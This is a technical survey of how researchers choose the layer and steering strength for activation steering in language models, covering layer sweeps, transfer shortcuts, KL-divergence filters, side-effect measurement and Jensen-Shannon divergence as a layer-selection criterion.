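McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a layer after seeing favourable results could introduce bias. They suggest that steering at an earlier layer leaves more layers to process the change and perhaps correct it. If so, the choice of layer may explain part of the gap between the 70B model and the others, since the 70B model was steered at the shallowest relative depth. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Gemma 2 27B was also steered at the more favourable of its two layers and still stayed below 1%. The bias matters less for their later experiment, in which switching off 26 features made self-correction rarer, because they had fixed layer 33 before running it and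 used that layer in both conditions.

Fixing the layer in advance avoids this bias. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, which uses steering during training, always uses the layer just after the middle (L/2 + 1 in a model with L layers), so none of its reported results depends on a search for the best layer in each model. However, results from a fixed layer may understate what the method can do.

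### Shortcuts and their risks

The least drastic shortcut is to sweep only part of the model. Hundia and colleagues skipped the layers before layer 10, which saves almost a third of the runs in a 32-layer model. Skipping early layers is fairly safe for mean-difference vectors, which rarely work there. Skipping late layers is riskier, because some concepts can be steered only near the output. If the best score falls on the first or last layer tested, the true peak may lie outside the range, so the sweep should continue in that direction.

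Another option is to test every third layer and then the skipped layers near the best one. In a 32-layer model, this means testing about 15 layers instead of 32. It works if scores change smoothly from layer to layer, which is usually a reasonable assumption. But the trained vectors of Sinii and colleagues failed at two adjacent layers of Qwen and worked well at the layers on either side. If the first pass tests a layer like that, it can make the whole region look bad.

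Copying a layer from another paper requires no testing, and it is reasonable when the model, the kind of behaviour and the steering method are the same. Even then, the layer number may be out of date, as the two versions of the Llama 2 sweep show. The number also depends on how the other paper counted layers and on the token position where it read the activations.

A layer chosen on a base model will probably also work for its chat version. When Panickssery and colleagues computed vectors from the base version of Llama 2 7B and added them to the chat version, the vectors still worked, especially between layers 10 and 15, a range that includes the chat model's own best layer. They tested only one pair of models, though, and heavier retraining could change which layer works best.

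Matching relative depth across models is less reliable. Layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B corresponds to layer 32 or 33 in the 80-layer Llama 2 70B, close to the 30 that Tan and colleagues found. It corresponds to layer 16 in the 40-layer Qwen model, five layers before the best one, and to layer 11 in Gemma 2 2B, where the best is layer 14. The rule is therefore more accurate within the Llama 2 family than outside it. How much a five-layer error weakens steering depends on how flat the peak is, which only a sweep of the new model can show.

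The fixed rule of L/2 + 1 has a similar record. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B both have 28 layers, so the rule gives layer 15 for each. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, a short validation sweep also picked layer 15 for Qwen, and that layer was the best on the test data. For Llama, the sweep picked layer 10, one of two layers that tied for best on the test data. The paper recommends such a sweep for any new architecture, with 500 training examples set aside for validation. Because steering is part of training here, each candidate layer needs a short training run, and the whole search takes roughly one extra pass through the training data.

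*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence against transferring layers. It tests up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using two kinds of vector that are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt, such as English words with their French translations. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block. A task vector is the activation that a prompt with examples produces, and it replaces the activation in a prompt without them.

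Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer in each model. The best layer varied widely between models and between tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. Task vectors often did well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers, so choosing the wrong layer could hurt performance. The researchers also compared the models' designs, including the number of layers and attention heads, and found no pattern that explained which models were hard to steer, apart from unusual behaviour in Gemma 2 9B. A similar architecture is therefore a weak reason to use the same layer in another model.

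Part of this variation is probably noise. Da Silva and colleagues used only 50 word pairs per task for function vectors, which they considered enough because they were looking for large effects. For a 32-layer model, they searched up to 2,048 combinations of layer, strength and number of heads and took the best score on the same 50 pairs, so which layer came out best depended partly on chance.

Their evidence that steering often fails is stronger, because picking the best of so many settings can only make the results look better. Even with the best settings, function vectors reached 90% of the accuracy of a five-example prompt in only 52% of model-task combinations. Task vectors, for which they searched only over layers, did so in 35%.

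Mean-difference vectors for behaviours may transfer better than these two kinds. The best layers in the four models that Tan and colleagues swept differ by less than 0.2 in relative depth, but four models are too few to establish a rule. A copied or scaled layer number is therefore best used as the centre of a short sweep. If that number is 13, testing layers 7, 10, 13, 16 and 19 with both signs takes ten steered runs, which is enough to notice a large error but not to find the exact peak.

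## Choosing the layer and the strength together, with side effects in view

A layer sweep at a single steering coefficient can pick the wrong layer, because one layer may need a coefficient of 3 before the behaviour appears while another produces broken text at 2. Suppose that at a coefficient of 1, layer 18 raises a behaviour by 18 points and lowers accuracy on general-knowledge questions by 4 points, while layer 10 raises the behaviour by 10 points and lowers accuracy by 1. A sweep at that coefficient would pick layer 18. But if layer 10 at a coefficient of 3 raises the behaviour by 31 points and also lowers accuracy by 4, it is the better layer for anyone willing to lose 4 points of accuracy. A fair comparison tests several coefficients per layer, measures side effects as well as the behaviour, and compares each layer's best effect at the same level of side effects.

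### The useful coefficients differ between layers

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) steers a model that plays a human user to write shorter, more informal messages. It tests layers 1 to 31 at coefficients of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with 100 requests for each combination. In layers 11 to 13, the largest coefficient worked best. From layer 16 onwards it often did no better than the smallest, and from layer 19 it was sometimes worse. Testing only 0.1 would therefore have understated the advantage of layers 11 to 13.

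The settings that steer most effectively may also damage the output. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers generated prose between calm and stormy, tests 28 layers at eight strengths each. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strength, but the text became less coherent as the strength rose.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that a poor result at one fixed setting may therefore mean that the vector is weak, or that the test missed the settings where it works. In their experiments, steering worked over a broad range of layers and coefficients for some concepts, while for others it had a narrow peak and got much worse after a small change in either.

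### How effect and damage grow with the coefficient

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the shape of both curves for mean-difference vectors. Its proofs use a simplified model in which each context has a single vector, a matrix turns that vector into logits, and a concept is a set of tokens. This model has no stack of layers, so the theory covers the effect of strength but not the choice of layer.

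In the theory, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as α rises. Damage is measured by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token of ordinary text. Close to α = 0, the increase in cross-entropy is approximately

ΔCE ≈ ½ V α²

V is based on each token's average log-probability after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. It is the variance of this difference over the model's likely next tokens, averaged over contexts.

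If cross-entropy rises by 0.02 at α = 1, the formula gives a rise of 0.08 at α = 2 and 0.18 at α = 3. Perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, then rises by about 2%, 8% and 20%. While the steering effect is still roughly proportional to α, doubling α roughly doubles the effect but quadruples the rise in cross-entropy. Once the S-curve flattens, increasing α further raises cross-entropy with almost no gain in effect.

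The quadratic growth eventually stops too. In a real transformer, a very large αv is much larger than everything else in the residual stream, and the final normalisation removes its length. The output then depends only on the direction of v, and cross-entropy levels off. A flat damage curve at high strength therefore means that the output no longer depends on the prompt.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT to models with 8 billion parameters. Their main experiments steered a middle layer, and further runs steered early and late layers. Cross-entropy followed the predicted shape across the layers tested. The concept curve was less regular and fit the prediction worst at early layers, where the tokens that became dominant were less often related to the concept. Steering early layers therefore tends to produce less of the intended effect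 relative to the damage it does.

One suggestion is to choose the steering coefficient α in two steps. The first step finds the largest α that can be used before the output collapses onto a few tokens or stops depending on the prompt. The second step finds the α below that limit that has the strongest steering effect while keeping the loss of quality within a set tolerance. Repeating both steps at each layer with the same tolerance lets us compare the layers' steering effects at equal loss of quality.

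### Scaling the coefficient by activation norm

Because the residual stream usually grows with depth, it can help to set the size of the push relative to the stream. One runs some ordinary prompts without steering, records the stream's mean norm r at each layer, and computes

η = |α| × ‖v‖ / r

If v has norm 4 at two layers where the stream has norms 20 and 80, a relative strength η of 0.1 requires α = 0.5 at the first layer and α = 2 at the second. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* uses eight values of η between 0.05 and 0.5 at every layer.

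Steering at the same relative strength can have different side effects at different depths. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered seven behaviours at seven depths with η fixed at 0.20 and measured how much steering each behaviour changed the other six. At a relative depth of about 0.42, the average change in their probability was 0.036, two to six times the 0.006 to 0.016 measured at the other depths. Three of the four models steered best close to that depth. Norm scaling is therefore a good way to set the grid of strengths, but the side effects still have to be measured at each depth.

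### A two-stage search

Testing every layer at every coefficient takes a lot of compute, and Raj's search avoids most of those tests. He applied it to contrastive activation addition in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. He measured the effect of steering as the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, after rescaling the probabilities of the two possible answers to sum to 1.

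1. Compute a vector for each behaviour at every layer, and rescale the vectors so that all seven behaviours have the same length within a layer.
2. Steer at every layer with α = −1 and α = +1 on the validation questions. The layer with the widest gap between the two scores becomes the anchor.
3. Test the nine layers centred on the anchor at nine coefficients, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5.
4. At each of these layers, take the largest increase at any positive coefficient and the largest decrease at any negative one, and add them. Choose the layer with the largest sum.
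5. At that layer only, test general capabilities at each coefficient. For each direction, keep the coefficient with the largest effect among those that stay within the allowed loss.
6. Fix the layer and the coefficients, and test them on new questions.

Step 4 uses the best coefficients for each layer, whereas a sweep at ±1 uses the same ones for every layer. The sum can still favour a layer that works mainly in one direction, as can the gap between the two signs in a simple sweep.

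With 32 layers and 50 validation questions, steps 2 and 3 cost

32 × 2 × 50 + 9 × 9 × 50 = 7,250 evaluations

The full grid of 32 layers and nine coefficients takes 14,400 evaluations, about twice as many as the two-stage search. The window repeats the first stage's runs at α = −1 and α = +1, and α = 0 gives the same answers at every layer, so it only needs to be run once. Reusing these results reduces the two-stage search to 5,950 evaluations and the full grid to 12,850.

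The saving depends on the first scan finding the right region. If a layer works well only at α = 2 and lies more than four layers from the anchor, the search never tests it at that strength. A safer version would add a window around any other peak in the first scan.

| Model | Layers in model | Chosen layers, counted from 0 | Relative depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 11 to 13 | 0.34 to 0.41 |
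| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | 12 to 16 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 32 | 13 to 15 | 0.41 to 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 17 to 19 | 0.61 to 0.68 |

Within each model, the best layers for all seven behaviours are close together. For Llama 2, layer 13 is best for five of the seven, which agrees with the older sweeps. Qwen 2.5 is the exception to the middle-layer rule. Its best layers are deeper than any in the sweeps by Panickssery et al. and Tan et al. The L/2 + 1 rule would have put the vector at layer 15, two to four layers too early.

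### How much capability the chosen settings cost

Raj limited the loss of accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU for academic knowledge, ARC-Challenge for science questions and HellaSwag for everyday situations. A coefficient met a 3-point budget only if, on each benchmark, the 95% lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy was no worse than −3 points. The four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 cases.

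| Allowed loss | Cases with a usable coefficient | Of these, effective and within budget on new questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (77%) |

The behavioural effects carried over well to new questions, with an average gain of 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the test questions. Most failures came from the capability tests. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 cases kept their effect, but only 9 stayed within the allowed loss.

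Some of these failures may be statistical, as Raj acknowledges. If steering turns 5% of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, accuracy doesn't change. But the paired formula still puts the lower bound at least 1.3 points below zero, so the setting fails a 1-point budget. Testing against a very tight budget therefore takes thousands of questions.

Other abilities declined even when steering stayed within the budget. At the coefficients chosen for the 3-point budget, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that need written working, fell by 10.2 points. The maths result rests on only 64 problems, and 14 of the 56 cases showed a clear drop on their own. The rise in perplexity was strongly correlated with the relative strength η, so weaker steering would probably have reduced it.

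A more basic limitation is that the search chooses the layer on behaviour alone and considers capability only in step 5, when the layer is already fixed. In the example at the start of this section, Raj could follow his rule, pick layer 18 for its large effect, and then cut its coefficient back to 1 without checking whether layer 10 has a larger effect for the same loss of capability.

Saving compute is a good reason for this order. The three benchmarks have 4,418 selection questions, so testing nine coefficients at one layer takes 39,762 evaluations, far more than the layer search. Testing them at all nine layers in the window would take over 320,000. A reasonable compromise is to carry the two or three best layers into step 5, or to measure damage across the whole search with a method that needs less compute.

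### A KL ceiling as a filter

KL divergence on ordinary prompts is one such measure. For each prompt, one compares the next-token probabilities p of the unsteered model with the probabilities q of the steered one:

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the divergence is 0 when steering leaves the probabilities unchanged. If only two tokens are possible and steering lowers the probability of the first from 0.73 to 0.50, the divergence is 0.11. Each prompt needs one steered pass, but no generated answer or judge.

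In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) used KL divergence as a filter. They searched every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth, with whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3 for methods that add a vector. In a 32-layer model, this gives about nine layers and 54 steered settings to test. They measured the KL divergence at the last token of everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset and discarded every combination of layer and coefficient whose average exceeded 0.1. From the rest, they took the combination with the best validation score.

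These invented results for four layers show the filter at work. Each row gives the layer's best tested coefficient.

| Layer | α | Gain in the behaviour (points) | KL on ordinary prompts | Passes the ceiling of 0.1? | Estimated gain at KL = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3 | 14 | 0.03 | Yes | 26 |
| 14 | 2 | 27 | 0.08 | Yes | 30 |
| 18 | 2 | 34 | 0.19 | No | 25 |
| 22 | 3 | 12 | 0.06 | Yes | 15 |

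Layer 18 has the strongest effect but fails the filter, so layer 14 is the best choice. Layer 18 might pass at a smaller coefficient, so the filter should apply to each combination of layer and coefficient, not to whole layers. The last column estimates each layer's gain at exactly the ceiling. For small coefficients, the gain grows roughly with α and the divergence with α², so the estimate is the gain multiplied by √(0.1 / KL). Layer 14 still ranks first. The estimate for layer 10 is the least reliable because it assumes that the gain keeps growing up to a coefficient of about 5.5. Dividing the gain by the KL divergence would not compare layers at equal damage, because that ratio rises as the coefficient shrinks.

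Siu and colleagues also ran the search without the filter on three models. Steering then had a stronger effect on refusal and hallucination, but the average change in behaviours they had not targeted often more than doubled. This suggests that the strongest settings are often damaging and that a check on ordinary prompts catches many of them.

Considerable side effects still remained after filtering. Averaged over the five steering methods, reasoning scores changed by less than 2%. Social behaviours such as sycophancy, and moral and political judgements, changed by more than 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and by about 5% in the other two models. Someone who monitored only reasoning benchmarks would have concluded that steering did almost no harm.

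A ceiling of 0.1 on divergence also suits some behaviours better than others. A refusal vector should not change the answers to harmless instructions, so any divergence there is a side effect. But a vector for informal style is meant to change the answers to ordinary prompts, so a strict ceiling would rule out a vector that works as intended. In that case, one can measure divergence on prompts where style should make no difference, such as questions with a one-word answer, or measure quality directly instead.

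### Smaller searches

Free-form answers take longer to generate and judge, so researchers often search fewer combinations of layer and coefficient. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tests only layers 16 and 20, each at coefficients from 1 to 5. It keeps the combination that produces the strongest trait while average coherence is at least 75 on the judge's scale, then refines the coefficient in steps of 0.1. Each combination is tested on only five questions, so the choice between the two layers depends largely on chance.

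*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) first picks the layer with the widest range of effects and then refines the strength there. It discards any setting at which the model completes fewer than 80% of its tasks. This cutoff is easy to apply, but it does not distinguish a completion rate of 81% from one of 100%. If two layers have similar effects, the one with the higher completion rate is the better choice.

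Robertson and colleagues instead used an optimiser that chose each combination of layer and coefficient based on the scores so far. They allowed 50 trials per concept, over all layers and nine coefficients, and tested 20 concepts in each of three models. On average, the optimiser took 13.7 trials to come within 5% of the best score it found in the run. It took 8.2 when restricted to the 15 layers where the contrastive pairs gave the most consistent directions. The restriction clearly lowered the score in 8 of the 60 cases, by up to 10.8 points on a 100-point scale.

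Fifty trials of 50 questions each require 2,500 evaluations, about a third as many as Raj's search, but they leave most combinations untested. The optimiser also tends to return to settings that scored well by luck, so its final choice should be tested on new questions.

### Damage that the usual checks miss

Every measure of damage has blind spots, and most of them concern longer text.

| Measure | What it needs | What it can miss |
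| --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence at the last prompt token | One steered pass per prompt | Damage that appears later in the answer |
| Cross-entropy or perplexity on existing text | One steered pass per text | Errors that build up when the model continues its own text |
| Multiple-choice benchmarks | Scores for a few fixed options | Rambling, repetition and answers that never end |
| A judge's fluency or coherence score | Generated answers and a judge | Fluent answers that are wrong |
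| Problems with written solutions | Long answers and a way to check them | Abilities outside the chosen task |

Harabor, Ye and colleagues found in *Ghost Hunt*, a LessWrong post from November 2026, that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. This is probably because such a benchmark only compares a few options at a single point in the output. The right letter can remain more likely than the others even when the model can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

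Raj generated free-form answers at the settings chosen for the 3-point budget, in 288 sets of three, with one answer steered in each direction and one unsteered. In 12 sets, at least one answer hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 when it was steered against refusal or towards hallucination. He removed these sets before judging, so the scores leave out the worst failures.

The intended effect did not always carry over to written answers either. On a scale from 0 to 4, negative steering lowered the average sycophancy score from 2.29 to 1.35 and positive steering raised it to 2.77, as intended. But steering in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08.

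If the judge is lenient, damaged text can count as success, and a layer sweep can favour the layer that damages the text most. Taimeskhanov and colleagues asked their judge only whether a concept was present, and any related word was enough. When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards "evil", the judge accepted text with words such as "cold" and "sad", which produced a false early peak in the curve. Stricter instructions with counterexamples removed most of the peak.

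The measured side effects also depend on the prompts used for the check. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared steering methods over a range of strengths, using 15 measures. The intended effect and the side effects generally rose together. On prompts in languages other than English, steering often still worked, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant than on English prompts. They steered Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B only at layer 20 (relative depths of 0.77 and 0.48), so their results do not show which layer offers the best trade-off.

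A final check on the chosen layer and coefficient should compare long steered and unsteered answers to the kinds of prompts the model will receive in use. A judge should rate the behaviour and the text quality separately, and answers that never finish should count as failures.

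## Using Jensen-Shannon divergence to pick a layer

Testing every layer takes thousands of evaluations, so researchers have looked for a number they can compute at each layer to find the best one without the full search. One candidate is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Papers on steering and related methods compute it for three different pairs of distributions, and results for one pair do not apply to the others.

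### The definition and its upper limit

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, let M = ½(P + Q) be their average. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Suppose P gives three possible next tokens the probabilities (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) and Q gives them (0.15, 0.70, 0.15). Their average M is (0.425, 0.425, 0.15), and

KL(P‖M) = 0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.425) + 0.15 × ln(0.15 / 0.425) = 0.193

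The last token adds nothing because its probability is the same in both distributions. KL(Q‖M) has the same value by symmetry, so the JSD is 0.193 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

The JSD is 0 when P and Q are identical. It cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693, because M is always at least half of P and at least half of Q, so neither ratio inside the logarithm can be larger than 2. It reaches ln 2 when P and Q have no outcome in common. In papers that use base-2 logarithms, the upper limit is 1.

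Morise (2026) uses another interpretation of the JSD in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. If someone picks P or Q by a coin toss and draws one outcome from it, the JSD is the average amount of information the outcome gives about whether it came from P or Q. A value of ln 2 means one outcome always reveals which distribution it came from.

KL divergence has no upper limit, and rare tokens can dominate it. If a token has a probability of 0.1 under P and one in a million under Q, it adds 1.15 to KL(P‖Q) but only 0.035 to the JSD. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) uses JSD for this reason. It compares film recommendations, and the first part of a film's title may be likely in one condition and almost impossible in the other.

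For small changes, the JSD is about a quarter of the KL divergence. In the earlier example, where a probability fell from 0.73 to 0.50, the KL divergence was 0.11 and the JSD is 0.028. A limit set for one measure therefore needs converting before use with the other.

### Three comparisons under one name

| Name used below | Distributions compared | Steered runs needed? | What a large value means |
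| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation JSD | Positive and negative activations at one layer | No | The layer's activations differ between the two kinds of text |
| Output JSD | The model's next-token probabilities with and without an intervention at one layer | Yes | The intervention changes the output a lot |
| Logit-lens JSD | The next-token prediction read from an intermediate layer and the final prediction | No | Later layers still change the prediction a lot |

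A paper that reports choosing its layer "by JSD" should make clear which of these it computed, because a layer can score high on one and low on another. For example, the activations may differ clearly at a layer where adding their difference hardly affects the output.

### Activation JSD and its missing step

Wang and Shu (2024), in *Trojan Activation Attack*, proposed activation JSD as a rule for steering. At each of the middle layers, they compute the divergence between the positive activations a+ and the negative activations a−, and they take the layer with the largest value:

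ℓ* = the middle layer with the largest JSD(a+, a−)

The reasoning is that steering should be most effective at the layer where the two sets of activations differ most. The rule needs almost no extra computation, since anyone who has computed a mean-difference vector already has the activations.

But the formula needs probabilities, which cannot be negative and must sum to one, and activations meet neither condition. An activation such as (1.3, −0.4, 2.1) would require the logarithm of a negative number, so activations must first be converted into distributions. Neither the paper's method section nor the instructions published with the code name the step that does this, so anyone who wants to reproduce the rule exactly has to trace the calculation in the code.

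The choice matters because different steps can favour different layers. One option is to apply a softmax to the coordinates of each activation. Another is to divide each coordinate's absolute value by the sum of all of them. These invented activations at two layers show the effect:

| Layer | a+ | a− | JSD after softmax | JSD after dividing by the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.111 | 0.057 |
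| Y | (10, 8) | (8, 10) | 0.328 | 0.006 |

Using a softmax selects layer Y, while dividing by the sum selects layer X. The softmax depends on the gap between coordinates, which is 1 at layer X and 2 at layer Y, while dividing by the sum depends on their proportions. Because the residual stream usually grows with depth, the gaps tend to grow too, so a softmax without rescaling may select deeper layers for that reason alone. A single very large coordinate can instead lower the JSD. If both activations at layer Y also had a third coordinate of 20, the softmax would give that coordinate nearly all the probability, and the JSD would fall from 0.328 to less than 0.0001.

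Both versions also treat the coordinates of a vector as the possible outcomes of one random draw, which has no obvious meaning. A more natural version treats the texts as the random part. It projects every activation onto the steering vector, makes one histogram for the positive texts and one for the negative texts, and computes the JSD between them. This is well defined, but once the histograms no longer overlap, the JSD is exactly ln 2 however far apart they are, so all layers that separate the texts completely are tied. Other scores based on how well a layer separates labelled texts, such as the one in *LayerNavigator*, use the same activations without JSD.

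### The rule beside a sweep

*Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* comes closest to a published test of Wang and Shu's rule, using it to choose the layer for one steering method and sweeps for the others. The researchers compared CAA with two other kinds of vector. Freeform takes mean differences from pairs of ordinary written answers. The paper's own method trains a vector to make answers that show the behaviour more likely and the opposite answers less likely.

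| Model | Steering method | Basis for the layer | Layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Freeform | Activation JSD | 15 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | CAA and trained vectors | Earlier sweep by Panickssery and colleagues | 15 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Freeform | Activation JSD | 16 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | CAA and trained vectors | New CAA sweep with 50 held-out questions | 13 |

In each model, the JSD rule gave the same layer for every behaviour, including power-seeking and hallucination. The researchers did not repeat the Llama sweep for CAA. Their own trained vectors worked best at layer 15, but vectors from other layers also had some steering effect.

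The agreement on Llama is only weak evidence for the rule. The researchers used each layer with a different steering method and never steered with the same vectors at both the JSD layer and the sweep layer. On Mistral, for example, Freeform vectors at layer 16 failed to raise or lower hallucination satisfactorily, while CAA vectors at layer 13 could at least raise it. This difference may come from the layer or from the texts used to make the vectors. On Llama, where all three methods used layer 15, the two mean-difference methods still steered truthfulness much less than the trained vectors did, so the kind of vector clearly matters.

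The sweep results are also uncertain. The Llama figure of layer 15 matches the early version of the CAA sweep, but the final version gives layer 13. On Mistral, 50 questions may be too few to tell whether layer 13 or layer 16 is better.

Restricting the search to the middle layers makes near-agreement likely by chance. If the rule considers layers 10 to 20, a layer picked at random from that range has a 7 in 11 chance of being within three layers of layer 13. Both models have 32 layers, so always steering at the midpoint, layer 16, would have done about as well as the rule without computing anything.

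A proper test would use the same set of vectors throughout. One would compute the activation JSD at every layer, sweep several coefficients per layer, and then steer on new questions at the layer JSD picks, the layer the sweep picks and the midpoint. If the behaviour rose by 20 points at the sweep's layer and by 18 at each of the other two, the JSD rule would be only 2 points worse than the sweep but no better than the midpoint. Because the rule gave one layer for all behaviours, the test should include behaviours whose best layers differ. Otherwise it cannot show whether the rule's choice depends on the behaviour or only on the model.

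### Logit-lens JSD belongs to a decoding method

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses JSD to choose a layer, but it changes how a model turns its predictions into text instead of steering the model by adding to the residual stream. At every token, it uses the logit lens to read a prediction from each of several earlier layers and computes the JSD between each of these and the final prediction. It then subtracts the log-probabilities of the earlier layer with the largest JSD from the final ones. A token whose probability rises from 0.1 at that layer to 0.4 at the end gets a score of ln 4, while a token with the same probability at both gets 0. This is meant to favour facts that the later layers contribute.

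Chuang and colleagues based DoLa's layer selection on how predictions develop in a 32-layer LLaMA model. When the model answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, the JSD stayed high into the last layers for the name "Wole Soyinka" and the year 1986. For words such as "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, the JSD became very small from the middle layers on. DoLa can therefore select a different layer for each token, whereas a steering vector is normally added at the same layer for every token.

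DoLa still needs some testing to choose a layer. Chuang and colleagues split each model's layers into two to four ranges, used validation questions to pick one range, and then used JSD to choose among the even-numbered layers in it. On one set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, they always picked the highest range, which starts at layer 16 in the 32-layer model.

The rule does not suit steering because it selects a layer whose prediction is still far from the final one. The embeddings can meet that condition even though they contain almost no information about the behaviour. The calculation also doesn't use contrastive pairs, so for a given text it would give the same layer for steering refusal, sycophancy or writing style.

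### Measuring output JSD layer by layer

Output JSD measures the effect of steering directly, so it is a better basis for choosing a layer than a comparison of activations. The procedure below shortlists layers for a longer test.

1. Compute a steering vector at every layer from the training examples.
2. Collect two sets of new prompts: some where the behaviour could appear and some ordinary ones where it should make no difference.
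3. Run each prompt without steering and save the next-token probabilities P.
4. Add the vector at one layer, run the same prompts again, and save the new probabilities Q. Set the coefficient so that the push is the same fraction of the residual stream's norm at every layer.
5. Compute the JSD between P and Q for each prompt, then average over the prompts in each set.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every layer, with both signs and at least two strengths.
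7. Shortlist layers with a clear effect on the first set and little effect on the ordinary prompts, then steer at those layers and score the behaviour itself.

The order in step 5 matters. If steering changes "yes" to "no" on one prompt and "no" to "yes" on another, the average probabilities stay the same, and a JSD computed from these averages would be 0. For longer answers, you can feed the same written answer to the steered and unsteered models and average the JSD over all its tokens.

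With 32 layers, two signs, two strengths and two sets of 50 prompts, the screen requires 12,800 steered passes and 100 unsteered ones. It doesn't generate answers or need a judge. *Power Steering* extends the mapping by computing the KL divergence of the steered output for each pair of source and target layers in Qwen3 8B.

For multiple-choice questions, however, output JSD saves no compute. The forward pass that gives Q also gives the logits of both answer letters, and their difference shows whether the behaviour became more or less likely. JSD can save compute only for free-form answers, where the direct test requires generating answers and judging them.

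### The same divergence for success and damage

Output JSD measures how much steering changes the model's output probabilities, but not whether they change in the intended direction. Suppose a model is about to answer a question, with probabilities of 0.70 for "No", 0.15 for "Yes" and 0.15 for the out-of-place word "the", and steering should make it say "Yes". Moving 0.50 of the probability from "No" to "the" would give the same JSD as moving it from "No" to "Yes".

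| Result of steering | "No" | "Yes" | "the" | Output JSD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full success | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.193 |
| Broken text | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.193 |
| Flat distribution | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.069 |
| Partial success | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.029 |

Full success and broken text have exactly the same JSD. Someone who picks the layer with the largest JSD would even choose the flat distribution over the partial success, although "Yes" is slightly more likely in the partial success and "the" has become more likely in the flat distribution.

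JSD cannot reliably distinguish a steering vector from its negative. For small coefficients, JSD grows with the square of the coefficient, so steering towards a behaviour and steering away from it give almost the same value.

Picking the layer with the largest JSD therefore finds where the vector changes the output most, whether or not the change is the intended one. At high coefficients, this may mostly select layers where the vector damages the output, because a layer scores high if the output soon stops depending on the prompt. A low value is more informative, because if the JSD stays near 0 at every reasonable strength on prompts where the behaviour could appear, the vector can hardly be changing the next token there.

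JSD does not measure the direction of a change, but this matters much less when it is used as a limit. On prompts where the behaviour should make no difference, every change is a side effect, and only its size matters. Output JSD can therefore replace KL divergence in a limit like the one Siu and colleagues used. Their KL limit of 0.1 corresponds to a JSD of about 0.025 when the changes are small.

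JSD's upper bound keeps it stable, but it also means that an average can hide rare failures. If steering completely changes the output on one of 50 prompts and doesn't affect the other 49, the average JSD is at most 0.693 / 50 = 0.014, well below a ceiling of 0.025. KL divergence has no upper bound, so the same failure could push its average far above the ceiling. Anyone who uses a JSD ceiling should also check the prompts with the highest JSD.

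### Measuring progress towards a wanted output

Several 2026 studies use JSD or KL divergence in ways that help with these problems, but none tests a layer chosen by JSD against a layer sweep.

One solution is to measure the distance to the output that one wants instead of the distance from the original. Yan and colleagues do this in their study of how hints about a user's race, gender or age change film recommendations. They wrote pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the user drops such hints, and ran them on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each layer, they then used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another:

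1. Run the conversation with hints and save its next-token probabilities and its activation at the last token.
2. Run the neutral conversation and save its next-token probabilities.
3. Run the neutral conversation again, but replace its activation at the last token of this one layer with the saved one.
4. Compute the share of the gap that the replacement closes:

score = 1 − JSD(patched, with hints) / JSD(neutral, with hints)

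A small constant in the denominator keeps the score stable, and Yan and colleagues limit the score to between 0 and 1. They also drop the 40% of samples with the smallest gap between the two conversations, since those samples have little difference to explain.

If full success is the wanted output in the "Yes" and "No" example, the unsteered model has a JSD of 0.193 from it. A layer that produces full success reduces this to 0 and scores 1, while a layer that produces broken text leaves it at 0.193 and scores 0. For steering, one could get the wanted output from a prompt that asks for the behaviour, then score the steered run instead of the patched one.

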